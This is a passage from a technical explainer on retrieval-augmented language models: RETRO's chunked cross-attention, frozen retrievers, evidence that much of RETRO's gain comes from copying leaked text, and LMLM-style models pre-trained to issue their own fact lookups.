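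RETRO's pre-training covered about 419 billion tokens, or 6.6 billion chunks, and neighbours had to be retrieved for each chunk. At 10 milliseconds per lookup, searching one at a time would take about two years, too slow to do during training. The neighbours can be found and saved beforehand only because the weights of BERT, which encodes the chunks, never change, so the distances between chunks stay the same throughout training.

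Training RETRO's retriever would have meant embedding far more text. The largest RETRO model trained for 200,000 steps, as REALM did, with a database of 600 billion tokens. Rebuilding the database every 500 steps, on REALM's schedule, would have required embedding it 400 times. That is 240 trillion tokens in total, more than 500 times as much text as the language model trained on, although the embedding network is much smaller.

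RETRO also needs a rule like REALM's ban on retrieving the source passage. It retrieves from its own training text, so the nearest neighbour of any training chunk would be the chunk itself, followed by the text the model has to predict. RETRO therefore discards neighbours from the same document as the training sequence. This rule does not catch copies of the passage in other documents, so the retrieved text can still sometimes contain the answer.

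### What each prediction depends on

RETRO processes text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, which it splits into 32 chunks of 64. Training maximises the total log-probability of the tokens in a sequence, as it does for an ordinary language model, except that each prediction can also use retrieved text:

L(X | θ, D) = Σᵤ Σᵢ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁); θ), where t = (u − 1)m + i

- X is the sequence of tokens x₁ to x₂₀₄₈, θ stands for the model's weights, and D is the database.
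- u is the number of the chunk, from 1 to 32, and Cᵤ is that chunk.
- m is the chunk length, 64, and i is the position inside the chunk, from 1 to 64.
- t is the position of the token in the whole sequence.
- Ret(C₁) to Ret(Cᵤ₋₁) are the neighbours, from D, of all the chunks before the current one.

For the first token of the third chunk, u is 3 and i is 1, so t is 129. The model predicts this token from the 128 tokens before it and from the neighbours of chunks 1 and 2.

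The neighbours of chunk 3 are not on the list because finding them requires all 64 of the chunk's tokens, which the model has not produced yet. If the model used these neighbours in training, it would learn from information it could never have when writing text. Leaving them out keeps RETRO causal, meaning that each prediction depends only on what comes earlier.

A drawback of RETRO's design is that the first chunk of a sequence has no neighbours. If a sequence opens with a biography of Dante, the sentence with his birth year probably falls in that 64-token chunk, so training pushes RETRO to memorise the date just as it would an ordinary model. This affects only one chunk in 32.

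### How the neighbours reach the model

The main part of RETRO is a decoder, the kind of network behind ordinary language models. A smaller network, the encoder, reads the retrieved neighbours and has two layers and about 19 million parameters. In the largest model, the parts added for retrieval raise the parameter count from 7.0 to 7.5 billion.

Each of the 32 chunks has two neighbours of 128 tokens, so a sequence comes with 32 × 2 × 128 = 8,192 retrieved tokens, four times the length of the sequence. The encoder processes the 64 neighbours separately and turns each retrieved token into a vector of 896 numbers. It can attend both forwards and backwards within a neighbour because it doesn't have to predict that text. It also receives the decoder's activations for the chunk that triggered the search, so the encoding of a neighbour can depend on that chunk.

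The decoder then reads the results through an operation that Borgeaud and colleagues call chunked cross-attention. It is built on ordinary cross-attention, which in its simplest form is

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

The vector h, with d numbers, is the decoder's state at one position in the text. The matrix Y holds the encoded neighbours, with one row for each retrieved token, so two neighbours give 256 rows. For simplicity the formula assumes that these rows also have d numbers. Q, K and V are matrices that the model learns. The calculation goes as follows:

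1. Qᵀh turns the decoder's state into a short query vector, roughly a description of what this position is looking for.
2. YK turns each retrieved token into a key vector of the same length, and multiplying the keys by the query gives 256 scores.
3. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
4. YV gives a value vector of d numbers for each retrieved token, and the output is their average under those weights. The network adds this output to h.

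If one neighbour contains "1265", and that token scores 8 while the other 255 tokens score zero, its weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 255), or about 0.92. Most of what reaches the decoder then comes from that token, so RETRO can extract a date from 256 tokens of text.

The chunked version decides which neighbours each position may read:

CCA(H, E)ₜ = CA(hₜ, Eᵤ), where u is t / 64 rounded down

H is the set of decoder states for the whole sequence, hₜ is the state at position t, and Eᵤ is the encoded neighbours of chunk u. Positions 1 to 63 get u = 0 and skip the operation. Position 64 is the last token of chunk 1, and its state is used to predict token 65, the first token of chunk 2. Chunk 1 is complete by then, so positions 64 to 127 can safely read its neighbours. Position 128 switches to the neighbours of chunk 2.

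Restricting each position to one chunk's neighbours reduces computation. A standard attention layer over 2,048 tokens compares about 4.2 million pairs of positions. Chunked cross-attention adds 2,048 × 256, or about 0.5 million. If every position read all 8,192 retrieved tokens, it would add 16.8 million. Putting the retrieved text into the input, as REALM does with one passage at a time, would make the input 10,240 tokens long and require about 105 million pairs per layer.

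This restriction does little harm, because the neighbours of chunk 1 still affect chunk 20 indirectly. They change the decoder's states in chunk 2, and the decoder's ordinary attention carries information from those states to later positions.

Borgeaud and colleagues tested these choices on a model with 247 million parameters, trained on a shortened schedule. The scores are bits per byte on held-out web text, and lower is better:

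| Version of the model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.987 |
| Reads the neighbours N but not their continuations | 0.950 |
| Reads the continuations F but not the neighbours | 0.895 |
| Reads both (standard RETRO) | 0.822 |
| Standard, but trained with one neighbour per chunk | 0.858 |
| Standard, but trained with four neighbours per chunk | 0.847 |
| Encoder does not see the chunk that triggered the search | 0.829 |
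| Cross-attention in every decoder layer | 0.860 |
| Cross-attention in one middle layer only | 0.823 |

The continuations alone give 56% of the improvement from retrieval and the neighbours alone 22%. Reading both works much better, presumably because the model can then check how well a neighbour matches the current text before using its continuation. Other design choices matter less. One layer of cross-attention in the middle of the network did almost as well as the standard one in every three layers, and using more than the standard number did worse. RETRO's ability to use its neighbours with so little cross-attention suggests that reading from them is easy to learn, which also bears on whether developers could teach it after pre-training.

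### Writing text with a lookup after each chunk

RETRO generates text one token at a time, in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it embeds the chunk using BERT, searches the database for neighbours, and passes them through the encoder. It then uses those neighbours to generate the next chunk. A text of 2,048 tokens takes 32 lookups. At 10 milliseconds each, they add about a third of a second, which Borgeaud and colleagues call negligible compared with the time needed to generate the tokens.

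Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, reproduced RETRO at NVIDIA and found a problem with short prompts. A question such as "Where was Dante born?" is far shorter than RETRO's 64-token chunks, so there is no completed chunk to search with and the model answers from its weights alone. They fixed this by putting filler tokens in front of the question, so that the question ends exactly where the first chunk ends. The answer then starts a new chunk, and the model can use the neighbours retrieved for the question.

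Long gaps between lookups are also a problem, because by the 60th token after a lookup the text may have moved on to another subject while the neighbours have stayed the same. Wang and colleagues therefore let the user choose how often to search. A single query takes about 0.1 seconds in their system, so searching after every token would add more than 6 seconds for each 64 tokens. They suggest searching often for short answers and less often for long passages.

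### Why chunks scale and tokens do not

kNN-LM, which stores a vector for every token in its database, shows what RETRO avoids by working with chunks. Each of its vectors has 1,024 numbers, at 4 bytes apiece, so every token of text costs about 4 kilobytes. For the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Borgeaud and colleagues put the total at 15 terabytes. RETRO needs one vector for every 64 tokens and indexes the same text in 215 gigabytes, about 70 times less.

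RETRO's full evaluation database has 1.75 trillion tokens and takes up 93 terabytes. Storing the same number of tokens individually would take around 7,000 terabytes. Retrieving chunks also requires fewer searches than kNN-LM, which does a lookup for every token it predicts.

When Borgeaud and colleagues gave both methods Wikipedia as a database, they had nearly equal perplexity on a standard benchmark of Wikipedia text. Searching by chunk could have made details harder to find, because a single vector has to summarise 64 tokens and a birth date may barely register in it. But RETRO's model reads the retrieved text itself, so the vector only has to lead it to the right passage.

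Wang and colleagues cut the storage much further. They split 330 billion tokens into 5.3 billion chunks, compressed each chunk's vector to 64 bits, and sorted the vectors into about 4 million clusters, each holding about 1,300 chunks on average. A search finds the clusters nearest to the query and looks only inside those. The index needs less than 400 gigabytes of memory, and each lookup takes 4 milliseconds when queries are run in large batches. Compression makes the distances approximate, so the search sometimes returns a chunk that is close but not the closest.

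### What a frozen retriever gives up

REALM trains its retriever using r(z), which measures how much each retrieved passage helps with the prediction. RETRO's retriever is frozen, so it will keep returning a certain kind of neighbour even if that kind never helps with predictions.

Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested how the choice of neighbours affects RETRO's perplexity. They trained a RETRO model with 630 million parameters, using a retriever designed for comparing sentences instead of BERT. Its perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval and 10.87 with its usual neighbours. When they changed only the neighbours, using ones that BM25 chose by counting shared words, perplexity fell to 8.95, which made the gain from retrieval about 60% larger.

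The embeddings missed most of these better neighbours, as only 22% of BM25's top four chunks appeared in the embedding search's top 1,000. Re-ranking those 1,000 by shared words lowered perplexity only to 10.46. BM25 probably does better because it finds text that the model can copy, which lowers perplexity but does not necessarily give the model more useful information. Running BM25 in full over a very large database also takes a lot of computation.

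BM25 is a fixed formula, though, and learns nothing from the language model. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of frozen retriever matters a great deal, but it does not show how much joint training would add. Doostmohammadi and colleagues switched retrievers only at test time, which shows that developers can change the retriever without retraining the model. That removes one of the drawbacks people associate with building retrieval into pre-training.

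The best comparisons for judging joint training come from fine-tuning on questions. In Balachandran and colleagues' experiments with REALM, a system whose retriever kept learning answered 37.9% of the development questions correctly, while one that retrieved its passages once and kept them fixed answered 33.1%. Adding a network to re-rank the fixed passages raised the second system's score to 35.8%, and using passages that people had marked as containing the answer raised it to 37.1%. *Atlas* (2022) also reports significant drops when the retriever stays fixed during fine-tuning. Freezing the retriever therefore lowers accuracy by several points on this kind of task, but better components around it can recover most of the loss.

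Borgeaud and colleagues seem to have accepted that BERT was a poor fit for questions. When they fine-tuned RETRO on Natural Questions, they used passages from DPR, the retriever trained to match questions with answers.

Developers can also freeze only the half of the retriever that embeds documents. The index then stays valid while the network that embeds queries keeps learning to search it better. Guu and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned REALM, and *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) does it with a reward based on the documents that each query retrieves. The paper adds a penalty that keeps the query network close to its starting point, so that it doesn't drift away from the fixed document vectors. In pre-training, this approach would avoid re-embedding the documents, but each change to the query network could change the neighbours of every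 chunk, so RETRO could no longer compute them in advance and would have to search during training.

Rubin and Berant (2023), in *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer*, avoided the problem by shrinking the database. They trained a retriever from scratch together with the language model and kept RETRO's chunked cross-attention. The lower half of the network produces the vectors for searching, and the upper half reads what the search returns. To teach the retriever, a separate language model estimated how much each candidate chunk would help to predict the next one:

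score = log [p(next chunk | candidate, current chunk) / p(next chunk | two preceding chunks, current chunk)]

The candidate includes the chunk that follows it, so the top and bottom of the fraction involve the same amount of extra text. A positive score means that the candidate helps more than the text just before the current chunk does. The retriever learned to rank candidates by these scores, and the model had lower perplexity on books, code and mathematical papers than strong baselines that included RETRO's approach. The model searches only earlier parts of the same document, up to about 16,000 tokens during training, so all the vectors fit in memory and the index never goes stale. But it can't look up a fact that the document doesn't contain, so this design can't replace the weights as a store of knowledge.

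A more promising route for a RETRO-like system may be to train the retriever first and then freeze it. *Revela* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a retriever with the next-token loss but without an index. The language model reads 16 chunks at a time, and when it predicts a token in one chunk, it can also attend to the other 15, giving more weight to those the retriever scores as similar. If a chunk helps, training raises its similarity score, much as in REALM. Training took about two days on four GPUs, and the resulting retriever scored 2.8 points higher on a code-retrieval benchmark than a 7-billion-parameter retriever trained on labelled pairs. A developer could train a retriever this way, embed the database once and follow RETRO's procedure unchanged.

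## What RETRO gained and how much of it was copying

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four RETRO models with 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters and, for comparison, four ordinary models with the same decoders but no retrieval, which had 132 million to 7.0 billion. RETRO predicted text better at every size, often by a wide margin. The gain could come from copying passages that appear word for word in the database, looking up facts that the weights lack, or predicting new text better in general. The headline scores from 2021 mix all three, and success at copying is a poor guide to how a model handles new text.

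### The 2021 results

The clearest comparison uses C4, a collection of web text. The scores are in bits per byte, so lower is better:

| Decoder size | Ordinary model | RETRO |
|---|---|---|
| 132 million | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 368 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 billion | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The smallest RETRO model did better than an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Results like this are the basis for the paper's claim that retrieval is comparable to making a model about ten times larger. The gain was 15% to 16% at every model size.

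RETRO's gain depended heavily on the size of its database. With 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia to search, the 7.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.78, no better than without retrieval. Its score, where lower is better, improved to 0.75 with 180 billion tokens, 0.71 with 900 billion and 0.66 with the full 1.75 trillion. The last increase, which roughly doubled the database, produced about 40% of the total gain.

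Borgeaud and colleagues also used the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, to compare this model with two much larger ones, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion). RETRO had the best (lowest) score on nine of the 16 subsets. It did especially well on GitHub code (0.199, against 0.358 for Jurassic-1 and 0.367 for Gopher) and on books from Project Gutenberg (0.400, against 0.890 and 0.652).

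Retrieval made almost no difference on two subsets. RETRO scored 1.164 on mathematics problems, against 1.177 for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.178 on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, against 1.200. Jurassic-1 beat both models on both subsets. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the neighbours were unhelpful, either because the database lacked the right text or because the search missed it. Mathematics poses a further difficulty, since a similar problem with different numbers has a different answer.

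Natural Questions, the set of real Google searches on which REALM scored 40.4%, tests factual knowledge more directly. The largest RETRO model, fine-tuned on this set and given 20 passages for each question, answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary model without retrieved passages. But Fusion-in-Decoder, which adds retrieval to Google's already trained T5 model, reached 51.4%, and an improved version reached 54.7%. Borgeaud and colleagues guessed that T5's design and training lead it to rely more on retrieved text than RETRO does.

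### Wikitext103

The most dramatic result, and the hardest to interpret, came from Wikitext103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. The team trained a small model on the benchmark's own training text, added RETRO's retrieval layers to it, and then tested it with different databases:

| Database | Tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
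| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of MassiveText | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

DeepMind's MassiveText collection supplied RETRO's training text and database. The model's weights are the same in every row that uses a database, so only the searchable text changed. DeepMind's ordinary model with 7 billion parameters scored worse, at 10.65 on the benchmark's validation text.

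The likely reason is that much of the test text was in the database. As a rough illustration, suppose that copied tokens have zero loss and the other tokens have the same average loss as with the Wikipedia database. If the model could copy 54% of the tokens, its average loss would fall from 2.94 nats (ln 18.97) to 1.37 nats (ln 3.92).

Borgeaud and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They removed the benchmark's validation and test articles from their Wikipedia data, and deleted any training document with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more to a test document. Jaccard similarity is the number of short runs of text that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. If a web page reproduces a test article of 1,000 runs and adds 1,000 runs of its own, the similarity is 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.5, so the whole article stays in the database. The paper attributes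 the low perplexity partly to overlap that this filter missed.

### Measuring overlap with the database

To find out how much such leakage mattered, Borgeaud and colleagues split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens. They retrieved each chunk's ten nearest neighbours from the training data, found the longest run of consecutive tokens that the chunk shared with any of them, and divided the length of that run by the length of the chunk:

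r(C) = s / m

Here s is the length of the longest shared run and m is the length of chunk C. A chunk that shares a run of 40 tokens out of 64 has an overlap of 0.625. They then computed bits per byte using only the chunks whose overlap is at most some limit α:

bpb(α) = total loss on chunks with r(C) ≤ α / total bytes in those chunks

At α = 1 this is the ordinary score. Lowering α removes the most heavily leaked chunks, so the resulting change in score shows how much a model benefits from leakage.

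On C4 and Wikitext103, RETRO and the ordinary models both did better on chunks that overlapped more with the training data, since an ordinary model can also memorise leaked text. RETRO benefited more from the overlap. Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledge this in their conference slides, and add that performance also improved on held-out tokens. RETRO still beat the ordinary models at α = 12.5%, where no chunk shares more than eight consecutive tokens with its neighbours. The paper concludes that leakage explains only a modest fraction of the gains.

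The filter is weaker than it looks, though, because a 64-token chunk made up entirely of copied eight-token runs could still pass.

Testing on new articles avoids this problem. The team collected 23 Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited in September 2021, months after DeepMind gathered the training data, and dropped articles made mostly of template text. They cover subjects such as Hurricane Ida and the tennis player Emma Raducanu. The table below compares this test with others, using the largest models. The last column gives the reduction in loss, so that tests with different units can be compared.

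| Test text | Ordinary model | RETRO | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 (perplexity) | 10.65 | 2.22 | 66% |
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 53% |
| C4 web text | 0.78 | 0.66 | 15% |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.65 | 0.61 | 6% |
| Summaries of articles | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1% |

Wikitext103 and the new articles are both Wikipedia text, and the main difference is that only Wikitext103 existed when DeepMind built the database. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of what retrieval adds on new encyclopaedic writing, although 23 articles are a small sample. This gain is also equivalent to a smaller increase in parameters than the C4 result suggests. The smallest RETRO model scored 0.79 on the new articles, about the same as an ordinary model with 368 million parameters, which scored 0.78. Based on interpolation between the ordinary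 models, retrieval helped about as much as having roughly two to four times the parameters at each model size.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they reproduced RETRO at NVIDIA. They trained RETRO and ordinary models in four sizes, with the same decoders and the same number of steps. The largest RETRO model had 9.5 billion parameters. All the models trained on the same 330 billion tokens, which also served as RETRO's database. On held-out text, the RETRO model with 148 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.99, close to the 13.18 of an ordinary model with 357 million. RETRO with 410 million scored 10.06, close to the 10.18 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. Retrieval thus improved perplexity about as much as tripling the parameters, and reduced the loss by about 10%.

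### Copying, token by token

In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) analysed individual tokens, whereas the DeepMind team had analysed whole chunks. They built a RETRO model similar in size to the 425-million-parameter one, with a database of 52 billion tokens. For each token in the validation text, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in a neighbour the model could read.

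Suppose a neighbour contains "the poet was born in Florence" and the text to predict is "Dante was born in Florence". "Dante" gets a count of 0 because it is not in the neighbour. The word "was" gets 1, "born" gets 2, "in" gets 3 and "Florence" gets 4.

The average loss on tokens with a count of 5 was only 6% of the loss on tokens with a count of 0. That alone does not prove much, because words in the middle of a familiar phrase are easy to predict even without retrieval. Norlund and colleagues therefore compared the loss on each token with retrieval on and off. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, and nearly all of the reduction came from tokens with a count of at least 1. At counts of 3 or more, retrieval almost never made a prediction worse. For tokens that did not appear in the neighbours, it helped roughly as much as it hurt, and the net result was slightly worse.

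Norlund and colleagues concluded that RETRO gains almost exclusively by copying, which directly challenges the original paper's claim. Their model and database were much smaller than DeepMind's largest, and their comparison model was RETRO with its retrieval layers removed, because they lacked the resources to train a separate one. They speculate that larger models improve mostly on non-overlapping tokens, but do not expect this to change the conclusion.

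This method also counts a looked-up fact as copying. If a neighbour gives Dante's birth year and the model uses it, "1265" has a count of at least 1, just like a token from a duplicated web page. The experiment is good evidence that neighbours do little for words they do not contain, but it does not show how much of the gain on overlapping tokens comes from leaked passages and how much from useful facts. Both were present, and duplicates were common. Among tokens with long matches, the number of tokens jumped at counts just above 64, which happens when a neighbour and its continuation both match the text exactly.

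Other evidence also points to word overlap. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that BM25 neighbours lowered RETRO's perplexity. They also found that the gain on each chunk correlated more strongly with the number of tokens the chunk shared with its neighbours (rank correlation 0.49) than with the closeness of their embeddings (0.33).

The effect of database size may be another sign of copying. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* tested ordinary models that received retrieved passages only at test time. Across its question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, a database with one token per model parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. RETRO's largest model got less than a tenth of its gain on C4 from a database with about the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The tasks and retrieval methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a very large database is much more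 likely to contain the exact passage being predicted, which matters much more for continuing web pages than for answering questions.

In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) showed that overlap also determines whether a model learns to use its neighbours at all. They added RETRO's layers to a pre-trained model with 345 million parameters and continued training it in ten separate runs, each with a different cap on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the chunk it was retrieved for. At test time, every model received neighbours with no cap on overlap.

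Raising the cap on shared tokens had almost no effect until neighbours could share 32 or more. Models trained below that level ended with a perplexity of about 10, while those trained above it eventually reached about 5.6. On Natural Questions, the models that had learned to use neighbours scored about twice as high as the others.

Norlund and colleagues had suggested training with neighbours that are similar in meaning but use different words, so that the model would learn to do more than copy. The 2025 results suggest that a model might ignore such neighbours. Replacing some of the retrieved text with a paraphrase of the chunk itself had the opposite effect and cut the training needed by about 40%, although the best perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann leave open whether the same threshold appears in a model that trains with retrieval from the start.

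### Looking up facts

Some of RETRO's copying is the intended use of a database, because it takes details from older text that help predict a new article. In a new Wikipedia article about the 2020 Summer Paralympics, RETRO predicted the originally scheduled dates, 25 August to 6 September 2020, much better with its neighbours than without. In another new article, about the 2021 All-Ireland football final, the neighbours helped it predict the name of the team Tyrone.

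The question-answering results are the best evidence of how well RETRO uses facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared their best scores with earlier systems. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, closed-book | 36.1 | 45.1 |
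| RETRO | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved text in its input | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| RETRO++ | 54.1 | 66.7 |

The original RETRO scored ten points lower on Natural Questions than an ordinary model fine-tuned to read retrieved text in its input. The gap probably comes from how RETRO reads retrieved text, not from the database or retriever, since both models used DPR passages. The original RETRO sends all retrieved text through its small encoder. RETRO++ puts the most relevant passage directly into the decoder's input, next to the question, and sends only the rest through the encoder, which raised the score by 13 points.

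RETRO++ beat the ordinary model with retrieved text by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 points on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training with retrieval, though part of it may come from the extra passages that RETRO++ can read through its encoder. Without fine-tuning on the questions, the difference on Natural Questions was smaller, with RETRO++ at 25.9% and the ordinary model at 24.4%. Tuning both models on general instructions raised these scores to 31.2% and 29.8%.

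RETRO also made somewhat fewer factual errors when writing freely. With Wikipedia as its database and the models always choosing the most probable next token, an error rate for names and similar details fell from 39.9% to 37.4%. But RETRO can also copy faults from the text it retrieves. On a set of test prompts, the measured probability of toxic output was 37% for the ordinary model, 40% for RETRO when it retrieved from its pre-training text, and 35% when it retrieved from Wikipedia.

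RETRO's neighbours could help with facts by supplying new information or by repeating text the model had already trained on. DeepMind's evaluation database held about four times as many tokens as the models had trained on, so RETRO could retrieve much text that was new to the ordinary models. But new text may not matter much. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* compared databases of unseen documents with databases drawn from a model's own training data, and the training data still produced 72% to 92% of the gain.

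Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025, *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*) found the same with larger models. Letting a model search its own pre-training data raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by as much on average as using about five times the computation in training. Widely used open training sets contained 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of those in a mathematics benchmark. When the researchers removed retrieved documents that overlapped with the questions, the MMLU gain hardly changed, and the mathematics gain shrank but remained substantial. Leaked test questions therefore do not account for all of the gain from retrieval, although these experiments used ordinary models and added search only at test time.

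### Predicting new text better in general

If retrieval improved a model's general ability to predict text, RETRO should do better even on tokens that its neighbours do not contain, and on tasks that need little outside knowledge. Norlund and colleagues' result for tokens with no overlap is evidence against the first prediction, at least for a small model.

Wang and colleagues tested the latter on nine standard benchmarks, without fine-tuning. RETRO's average accuracy was higher than the ordinary model's at every size, but only by 0.4 to 0.7 points. At the largest size, RETRO averaged 60.5% and the ordinary model 60.0%, although RETRO did worse on five of the nine tests. It would have been slightly behind without its 5.7-point gain on HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Every other model in the comparison scored close to 50% on HANS, the level of guessing. Wang and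 colleagues also note that scores like these vary with the wording of the prompt.

The two teams got different results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. DeepMind's largest RETRO model got 73% of the words right and the ordinary model 69%, with bigger gains at smaller sizes. In the NVIDIA reproduction, RETRO scored 72.7% and the ordinary model 73.9% at the largest size, and the smaller models differed by less than a point. DeepMind's database was about five times larger, which could explain the difference. DeepMind's paper has no overlap analysis for LAMBADA, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from copying.

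## Models pre-trained to write their own search queries

In RETRO, a fixed rule determines when to search and what for. In a newer design, the language model learns to make those choices itself from lookups added to its training text. Before pre-training, a separate annotator model inserts queries into the corpus where an outside fact would help, and a program adds the results. By learning to predict the next token in this text, the language model learns when to begin a query and what to write in it. It uses a result by reading it as earlier text, so it can be an ordinary transformer, without RETRO's encoder and cross-attention.

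Toolformer had already taught a finished model to call tools this way, through fine-tuning. The systems below train on lookups from the first step.

### LMLM: looking up one fact at a time

LMLM, short for Limited Memory Language Model, keeps its facts in a database of triplets, each with an entity, a relation and a value. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe the finished version of the system behind the Napoleon example. In LMLM's format, the sentence about Dante would read:

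Dante Alighieri was born in [Dante Alighieri, Birth Date → May 1265] May 1265.

The part in brackets is the lookup, and special markers separate its pieces in the real data. When the trained model writes the marker that ends a query, generation pauses while a program embeds the query and finds the closest entry in the database. If the similarity is at least 0.6, the program inserts that entry's value. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown".

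To produce the annotations, the team first had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark up a small set of passages. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on later text, and a model writing from left to right could never learn to produce those. Zhao and colleagues therefore briefly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the marked-up passages and deleted the 10% of lookups it predicted worst. They trained a second model of the same size on the cleaned passages and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Its lookups also filled the database with 54.6 million triplets about 9.5 million entities.

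### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

A lookup alone would not stop the model from memorising Dante's birth date. The date now appears twice, and an ordinary training loss would penalise the model for failing to predict the first copy, inside the brackets, where nothing before it reveals the year. The pressure to memorise would only have moved a few tokens earlier. LMLM avoids this with loss masking:

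L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t of the annotated text, and θ denotes the weights. The mask mₜ is 0 for the retrieved value and its closing marker, and 1 everywhere else.

The model still learns to write the query, because the query tokens count toward the loss. It also learns to use the result, because the second "May 1265" counts too, and the model can lower its loss by copying the date from the brackets. The loss leaves out only the tokens that would require knowing the date in advance.

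RETRO needs no mask because its decoder never predicts the neighbours. But those neighbours often lack the fact the model has to predict, in which case it can lower its loss only by memorising the fact. LMLM's training text supplies the exact value just before the model has to predict it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the mask by fine-tuning models on facts about invented authors. With an ordinary loss, the models quickly became good at predicting the values in those facts, but with the mask their loss on those tokens stayed high throughout, so they were not storing the facts.

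### How much LMLM gained

The team trained LMLM models with 124 million to 382 million parameters, along with ordinary models of the same sizes on the same Wikipedia text. LMLM had lower perplexity at every size, even when the team added the loss on the query tokens to the total and still divided by the length of the original text. On average, writing a query such as "Dante Alighieri, Birth Date" therefore adds less loss than predicting the date unaided.

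On FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports, the largest LMLM scored 31.9% and its ordinary counterpart 14.0%. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, they scored 50.8% and 22.7% respectively. Zhao and colleagues also compare LMLM with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 34.0% on FactScore and 29.2% on PopQA. That comparison gives LMLM an advantage, because the tests cover Wikipedia facts and LMLM searched a database built from Wikipedia, while Llama 2 had only its weights.

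Ordinary RAG is a fairer comparison. The team gave OpenAI's 355-million-parameter GPT-2 the four most relevant Wikipedia passages for each prompt and compared it with an LMLM of the same size. The LMLM did better on PopQA (52.0% against 37.5%) and slightly better on FactScore (23.9% against 20.1%). RAG did much better on T-REx, where the model completes a factual sentence (75.8% against 58.7%), probably because the sentences come from Wikipedia and the search finds them almost word for word.

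In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how many facts to move out of the weights. They ranked facts by how much more easily a model predicted each one with a lookup than without, then trained models that looked up none of the facts, all of them, or only the top-ranked ones. Perplexity and FactScore kept improving as the share of looked-up facts rose, and performance on general language tests did not suffer. For facts that can be written as triplets, they found no point at which leaving common ones in the weights was better, although the models were small and trained on little besides Wikipedia.

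### Editing and deleting facts

Facts in a database are easy to change. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The model must forget 5% of the material so thoroughly that a statistical test cannot distinguish it from a model that never trained on that 5%. When they deleted the matching database entries, the model passed the test without losing accuracy on anything else. NPO, a leading method that adjusts the weights instead, damaged the model's other knowledge.

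This experiment used an already pre-trained 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to perform lookups, so it tests masking and the database but not pre-training. A later system, Co-LMLM, passed the same test with a model that had used lookups throughout pre-training.

Deleting a fact from the database may not stop the model from producing it. The search returns the closest entry above a threshold, so the model can still retrieve the fact if the database also holds it under another spelling or in a related entry. The fact may also be in the weights if the annotator missed a mention of it in the training text, because the ordinary loss applied there.

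Zhao and colleagues also measured how much knowledge the weights hold by turning the database off. The 382-million-parameter LMLM then scored 38.5% on T-REx, below the ordinary model's 52.0%, and 12.8% on FactScore, against 14.0%. This is a larger drop than RETRO showed on text prediction when Borgeaud and colleagues switched off its retrieval, so masked lookups seem to reduce memorisation more. The weights still hold some knowledge, though, as the team acknowledges.

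### Co-LMLM: a query without words

LMLM's triplets can express only facts with a clear entity and relation, and the model has to write out each query in tokens. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. Its model writes a single marker to request a fact. A program takes the network's internal state at that marker, a vector that summarises the text so far, and uses it directly as the search query. The program then inserts the closest entry's text into the output, and the model continues from there.

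The database stores the same kind of vector. After training, the researchers ran the model over the corpus again and recorded its state at every marked fact, along with the fact's words. Wikipedia alone yielded about 240 million entries, and adding a large sample of web text raised the total to 2.2 billion.

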